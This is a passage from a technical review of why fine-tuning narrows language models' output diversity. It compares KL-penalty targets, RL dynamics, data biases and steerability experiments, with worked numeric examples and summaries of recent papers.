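The two studies also differ in that Go and colleagues compared four ways of approaching one target, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the target itself by changing the penalty that keeps the model near its reference. Suppose a reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, one earns a reward 1 higher than the other, and β is 0.1. The best possible model gives the worse answer a probability of 0.005% under a reverse-KL penalty and 4.8% under a forward-KL penalty. Wang and colleagues' models could therefore differ in diversity even if each matched its own target perfectly.

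A forward-KL penalty does not prevent concentration either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under such a penalty, the total probability of all strategies except the best is at most

$$\frac{\beta\,(1-\nu)}{\Delta},$$

where ν is the reference model's probability of the best strategy and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best strategy and any other. In the two-answer example, the limit is 5%. With β = 0.01 it would be 0.5%.

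Later researchers disagree about which penalty to use, partly because their goals differ. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties on the training examples where the model should keep its existing abilities, to preserve the reference model's range of answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse-KL penalty worked better for mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. It suggests this is because forward KL probably kept entropy higher than was useful.

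*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the GPT-2 experiments and shares three authors with the paper by Go and colleagues. Its target is the base model with all incorrect answers removed, and it trains models towards that target using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and used pass@1 to measure precision and pass@256 to measure coverage.

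Settings close to reverse KL gave high precision, and settings close to forward KL gave the best coverage of any method Kruszewski and colleagues compared. This supports the general trade-off in the GPT-2 results. They also warn that pure forward KL puts probability on poor answers, which is consistent with the low-φ texts among the GPT-2 samples. Their coverage measure needs only one correct proof per theorem, so it shows that the models could prove a wider range of theorems, but not that they found more ways to prove each one.

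## Finding the cause of the narrowing

When a model is narrower than it should be, the remedy depends on the cause. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between fine-tuning that fails because developers defined the wrong target and fine-tuning that fails because training didn't reach a correct target. The data can also be too narrow or too scarce. A kind of text that no longer appears in ordinary samples may still appear when a user asks for it. More than one cause can apply to the same model.

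| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The objective's own target is narrow | Estimate the target's diversity from the base model and the reward | The target is about as narrow as the model |
| Training misses part of a broad target | Keep the target and change the divergence, or train longer | Missing modes return |
| The data are narrow or scarce | Keep the method and change the data | Diversity follows the data |
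| The modes survive but are no longer the default | Ask for them, and score known examples with and without the request | Their probability rises sharply on request |

### When the target is already narrow

In RL with a KL penalty, the reward and the penalty are both averages over the model's own texts, so they combine into a single average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{a(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)}\right].$$

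Dividing $a(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ by its sum over all texts, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,a(x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right), \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

The first term of J is the same for every model, so the best possible model is p itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof and notes that the same mathematics underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a probability distribution.

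Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. They argue that the penalty contributes more to the success of this kind of training than reward maximisation does, since RL degenerates without the penalty, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without RL.

The formula also gives the odds between any two texts:

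$$\frac{p(x)}{p(y)} = \frac{a(x)}{a(y)}\exp\left(\frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that β is often much smaller. With β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

Suppose the base model gives the four good answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. Suppose also that the reward model scores A slightly above the other three, and scores wrong answers so low that the fine-tuned model no longer produces them.

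| Extra reward for A | β | Target probability of A | Effective number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | over 0.999 | 1.0 |

In the last two rows, a perfectly trained model would look collapsed to anyone who wanted all four answers.

Human disagreement can disappear in the same way. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that post-training can turn a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference. Suppose 55% of people prefer one answer and 45% the other, and the base model gives both equally often. A standard reward model sets the reward gap to the log odds, ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20. The target then gives the majority answer 55% of the time with β = 1, matching the share of people who prefer it, but 88% of the time with β = 0.1.

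When answers have equal rewards, as correct answers do under a right-or-wrong verifier, the target keeps their proportions from the base model at any β. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same holds when the penalty uses forward KL. When a rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer is more likely. In one of their simulations, the rarer of two good answers had a reward of 1 and the more common one had a reward of 0.75. Their formula predicted that the rarer answer would become the more likely one once β fell below about 0.13, and in the trained policy this switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

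Whether equal rewards make the target too narrow depends on what the developers want. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if it gives every high-reward text a high probability, so a target that keeps a large imbalance fails their test. Kruszewski and colleagues accept the imbalance because their target preserves every correct answer the base model could give. In the four-answer example, the base model's proportions happen to match people's, but they would not if the model had almost never given D.

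A researcher can estimate the target's diversity by sampling from the base model, weighting each text by exp(r/β) and adding up the weights for each kind of text. A kind's share depends on the average of exp(r/β) over all its texts, so comparing one example of each kind is not enough. Suppose two kinds of story are equally common in the base model and have the same average reward, but the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other. If the rewards are normally distributed and β is 0.1, the more variable kind is about 4.5 times as common in the target.

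The weights can also make a broad target look narrow. If the rewards of 1,000 base samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, again with β = 0.1, the weighted sample is about as informative as 370 ordinary ones. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a handful of texts hold most of the weight, so the estimate shows little variety even if the target is broad.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good text z as an anchor and replaces the reward of every text y above a quality threshold with

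$$r(z) + \beta\log\frac{a(z)}{a(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the formula for the target cancels a(y), so all good texts become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. It worked with both forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties, which supports their view that the shape of the target matters more than the type of penalty.

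MARA's target makes all acceptable texts equally likely, which still favours kinds of text that can be worded in more ways. A plot with 1,000 acceptable wordings would be 100 times as common as one with ten. In Dierking and colleagues' alternative, the developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises departures from that mix. In theory, this changes the share of each perspective but not the relative probabilities of the responses within it. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method pushed the model towards a rewarded position on one cultural value while moving its mix of positions on another closer to the chosen mix.

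### When training misses part of a broad target

Reverse KL has a reputation for dropping modes because it can do so when a model cannot represent its target. Suppose the target is a distribution over two-sentence replies, of which 49.5% are entirely in English, 49.5% are entirely in French and 1% are mixed. Suppose also that the model has to choose the language of each sentence independently, with the same probabilities each time.

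| Model | Mixed replies | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each sentence is English 99% of the time | 2% | 0.68 | 3.87 |
| Each sentence is English 50% of the time | 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Reverse KL favours the model that has almost lost French, while forward KL favours the one that writes both languages but gets half its replies wrong. An ordinary language model conditions on the first sentence when it writes the second, so it could match this target under either divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues use a similar contrast, between a two-parameter curve and a flexible distribution, to argue that the usual intuition about reverse KL may not apply to large models.

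A model that can represent the target may still not reach it in training. The formula for J implies that a model falls short of the best possible value by β KL(π‖p). A model that always answers A has a reverse KL of 0.92 nats from the four-answer target. If all four answers earn the same reward, its shortfall is 0.09 with β = 0.1 and less than 0.001 with β = 0.001. The target is practically the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty creates almost no pressure to reach it. Kruszewski and colleagues make the related point that the reward increasingly dominates the gradient as β shrinks.

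With no penalty at all, the objective is indifferent to the mix of correct answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training may still drift towards one of them. They study a simplified model that picks an outcome directly from a list. An outcome's advantage, A, is its reward minus the model's current average. Under gradient ascent with infinitely small steps, the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

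$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i A_i - \pi_j A_j.$$

Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger product of probability and advantage, so its lead grows. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.5. The ratio between the correct answers' probabilities rises from 1.5 to about 4.8 by the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 0.01. After that, the ratio changes more and more slowly, because advantages approach zero when nearly every answer earns the same reward.

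Sinha and colleagues' equation has no penalty or entropy term, so it doesn't support their claim that this collapse is inevitable under expected-reward training regardless of the algorithm or any entropy bonus. Adding a KL penalty gives the objective a definite target. The drift also depends on the update rule. If each step multiplied an answer's probability by a factor that depended only on its reward, the ratio in the example would stay at 1.5.

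Their clearest experiment uses a small grid in which 35 paths lead to outcome A and seven lead to outcome B, with equal rewards. They trained a policy with an entropy bonus and GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers. The policy found both outcomes early on but ended up reaching A almost every time. If the bonus applied to the entropy of whole paths, the best policy would use all 42 paths equally and reach A 83% of the time. On that assumption, the trained policy was less diverse than the one that best met the training objective.

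They also tested language models on problems with a known list of valid answers. Their modified algorithm, IPS-GRPO, divides an answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the group. The table shows the share of valid answers that appeared in each trained model's samples.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D reconstruction | Boolean programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
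| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The improvement is large, but IPS-GRPO changes the target as well as the training dynamics. Without a KL penalty, IPS-GRPO's stable solution gives equally rewarded answers equal probability, whereas GRPO with a KL penalty, the version used in this comparison, should keep the base model's proportions among those answers. GRPO's low scores could therefore reflect an imbalance already in the base model. The base model's scores would help settle this, but the published comparison doesn't include them.

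d'Aliberti and colleagues provide a cleaner test. They argue that a rare solution is hard to recover because it seldom appears in the model's samples and so contributes little to the gradient. Their remedy is to store one example of each correct solution that the model finds and keep training on it. They compared two versions of this replay, one that practised every stored solution equally and one that practised solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them. On graph colouring, equal practice produced about 0.6 more solutions per problem and raised pass@8 by 6.6 percentage points. Both versions stored solutions in the same way, so this result supports the idea that common solutions crowd out rare ones by appearing more often in training.

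A stronger KL penalty also preserved diversity in their experiments, but it lowered pass@8 somewhat. Replay gave better pass@8 than the penalty at the same level of diversity, averaged over three kinds of task. The penalty did better on Python and meal planning, though, because the starting model was already varied enough. Replay can only preserve solutions that the model has found at least once.

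The same simplified setting shows when entropy falls during RL:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\mathrm{Cov}_{x\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(x),\ \pi(x)A(x)\big).$$

Entropy falls when answers that are already likely tend to earn above-average rewards, which is common when RL starts from a capable model. If the likeliest answer is wrong, entropy can rise at first. d'Aliberti and colleagues cite *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) as evidence that RL reduces diversity. *Beyond Mode Collapse* lists Cui and colleagues' method among those that limit updates on high-covariance tokens. Limiting these updates slows the loss of entropy without changing the rewards, but a researcher would still need to check diversity among the correct answers separately.

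The best way to test the effect of the divergence is to vary it while holding everything else fixed, including the target, as Go and colleagues did with GPT-2 and Kruszewski and colleagues did with Lean proofs. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the narrowing to reverse KL, but its evidence is less direct. In its derivation, the target without an entropy bonus shrinks to the single highest-reward answer, so a model trained with forward KL to that target would be just as narrow.

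The DMPO method adds a training term that matches the model's relative probabilities for a group of samples to a distribution based on their rewards. This raised a measure of solution quality on hard optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9%. But the new term introduces a different target, adjusts for length and uses squared error instead of KL, so the gain can't be attributed to the choice of divergence alone. The measure is based on how close solutions are to the best known ones, so a model could improve its score without producing more kinds of solution.

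Repeating a run with different random seeds can also help identify the cause. If different modes survive in different runs, neither the target nor a consistent bias in the data can fully explain the narrowing. If the same mode survives every time, the cause is still unclear, because every run starts from a base model that already makes the same modes more likely.

### Narrow data and a preference for typical text

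Supervised fine-tuning has no separate reward, so its examples define what the model should produce. A model that learns them perfectly will be narrow if they cover few kinds of text. Having too few examples can also make the model narrower than the data, as happened with the small survey training sets.

Preference data can cause narrowing even when the reward model fits them well, because annotators may favour text that seems familiar. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that attributes lost diversity to biases in preference data. That paper introduced Verbalized Sampling, which prompts a model to describe a distribution over possible responses.

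A simple model shows how a preference for typical text would work. Suppose the learned reward is a text's true quality u(x) plus a bonus for being likely under the base model, γ log a(x). Substituting this into the target gives

$$p(x) \propto a(x)^{1+\gamma/\beta}\exp\left(\frac{u(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The bonus raises the base model's probabilities to a higher power, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole texts. With γ = β = 0.1, the four good answers have probabilities of 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, instead of the base model's 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If γ rises to 0.5, the most likely answer, A, has a probability of 0.84 and the least likely, D, has 0.0002, although people would rate all four equally good if familiarity played no part.

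Soft Preference Learning offers a way to counter this sharpening. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes it as separating entropy from the KL penalty and says that it improves variety in both wording and meaning. The KL penalty consists of a reward for entropy and a reward for staying likely under the base model, both with weight β. Giving entropy its own weight λ changes the objective and its target to

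$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[r(x)+\beta\log a(x)\big] + \lambda H(\pi), \qquad p(x) \propto a(x)^{\beta/\lambda}\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\lambda}\right).$$

If annotators have the bias described above, setting λ = β + γ restores the base model's proportions among equally good answers. It also makes quality count for less, because λ replaces β in the exponent. In the next table, good answers have a true quality of 0.5 and wrong ones 0, and the base model again spreads half its probability over ten wrong answers.

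| Setting, with β = 0.1 | Effective number of good answers | Share of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty, unbiased annotators | 3.6 | 0.7% |
| KL penalty, typicality bonus of γ = 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.2% |
| Same bonus, entropy weight raised to λ = 0.2 | 3.6 | 7.6% |

The typicality bonus reduces errors here because each wrong answer is rare. Raising the entropy weight removes the narrowing but produces many more wrong answers. Even if it improves diversity in practice, that doesn't prove that annotators prefer typical text, because the extra entropy would broaden most targets. Collecting new preferences from people told to ignore familiarity, then training in the same way, would test that explanation directly.

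### Is the method or the data to blame?

The main evidence that data causes the narrowing comes from supervised fine-tuning, which caused most of the loss of diversity in Olmo 3's Think line, whereas RL directly from the base model caused little. In Olmo 3's Instruct line and in Skobelev and colleagues' survey models, broader data or more data restored variety without a new training method.

Dierking and colleagues add evidence from preference training, showing that one-sided data can narrow a model whether a developer uses SFT, DPO or RLHF. They trained models towards one side of cultural-value questions, and the favoured side came to dominate under all three methods. They used SFT on three models but DPO and RLHF on only one each, so we can't rank the methods from their results.

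The best evidence that the training method causes the narrowing comes from experiments that hold the data fixed, such as those with Lean proofs. The models d'Aliberti and colleagues trained with RL also lost variety among correct solutions, even though there were no example solutions to imitate and no annotators whose taste could explain the result. The starting model's preferences could still determine which solution became dominant.

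The two sides mostly studied different stages of training and used different measures. An RL-trained model can keep its average embedding distance while losing distinct ways of colouring a graph, so the Olmo 3 result does not rule out the losses that d'Aliberti and colleagues found. The evidence suggests that training data explain much of the narrowing in supervised fine-tuning, and that in RL, reinforcing the model's own samples explains part of the narrowing among equally rewarded answers.

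One could compare the effects of data and training method directly by training copies of one base model on a narrow and a broad dataset with each of two methods, and using the same measures throughout. In RL, the model trains on texts it generates itself, so the "data" would have to include the prompts and whatever determines the reward. Each combination of dataset and method would need several random seeds to separate a consistent effect from luck.

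### Modes that survive but are no longer the default

A model that always gives the same kind of answer may still be able to give other kinds. Dierking and colleagues call the narrowing of a model's ordinary answers "default collapse" and its ability to adopt another perspective on request "steerability".

The researchers used CDEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that represent opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each end of six dimensions. They then tested the models on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training.

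With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. For a time, they could still take the opposing side when instructed to, but this ability declined as training continued, until the opposing view was hard to obtain even on request. The decline came later in free-form answers, and some checkpoints could still argue for a view whose multiple-choice option they no longer selected.

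To find out why steering failed, the researchers asked the models which option matched a described perspective. The models usually failed this task on the same questions where steering failed, so outright refusal explained only a small share of cases. The researchers then briefly trained the final Llama models, which had almost no ability to recognise or adopt the opposing view, on recognition questions alone. Both abilities rose to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained defaults.

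The fast recovery suggests that training had not erased the knowledge. The recovery is weaker evidence that recognition was the cause, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one could have helped directly with the other. The experiment also used deliberately one-sided training and only two positions per question. A chatbot trained on many kinds of data could lose steerability more slowly, or only on some subjects.

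For a fine-tuned model, the simplest test is to ask for the missing kind of text. If a model ends every story with a wedding, the researcher can ask for a tragic ending, first by naming it and then by giving an example, or can try Verbalized Sampling. A good tragic ending shows that the model can still write one, but a failure might mean only that the prompt was poor.

Scoring known examples gives a more precise result. The researcher computes the probability of existing tragic endings under both the fine-tuned model and the base model, with and without the request. If the fine-tuned model gives these endings a low probability by default but the request raises it to about the base model's level, the mode has survived. If the request raises the probability much more in the base model, the fine-tuned model has probably lost some of its ability to write tragic endings. The comparison should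 also include endings that the fine-tuned model still writes often, to allow for a general change in style.

Researchers can also train a model to keep a wider range available on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains Qwen3-8B with numbered roles in the system prompt and rewards answers that differ from those given under the other roles, provided they meet a quality threshold. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades with the roles, 122% more than the original model. Without the roles, it is meant to give a single ordinary answer. This shows that a model's default answers can be much narrower than the range it can produce. However, the extra training may have made the additional shades easier to reach, so the result does not show that the original model could already produce that range.
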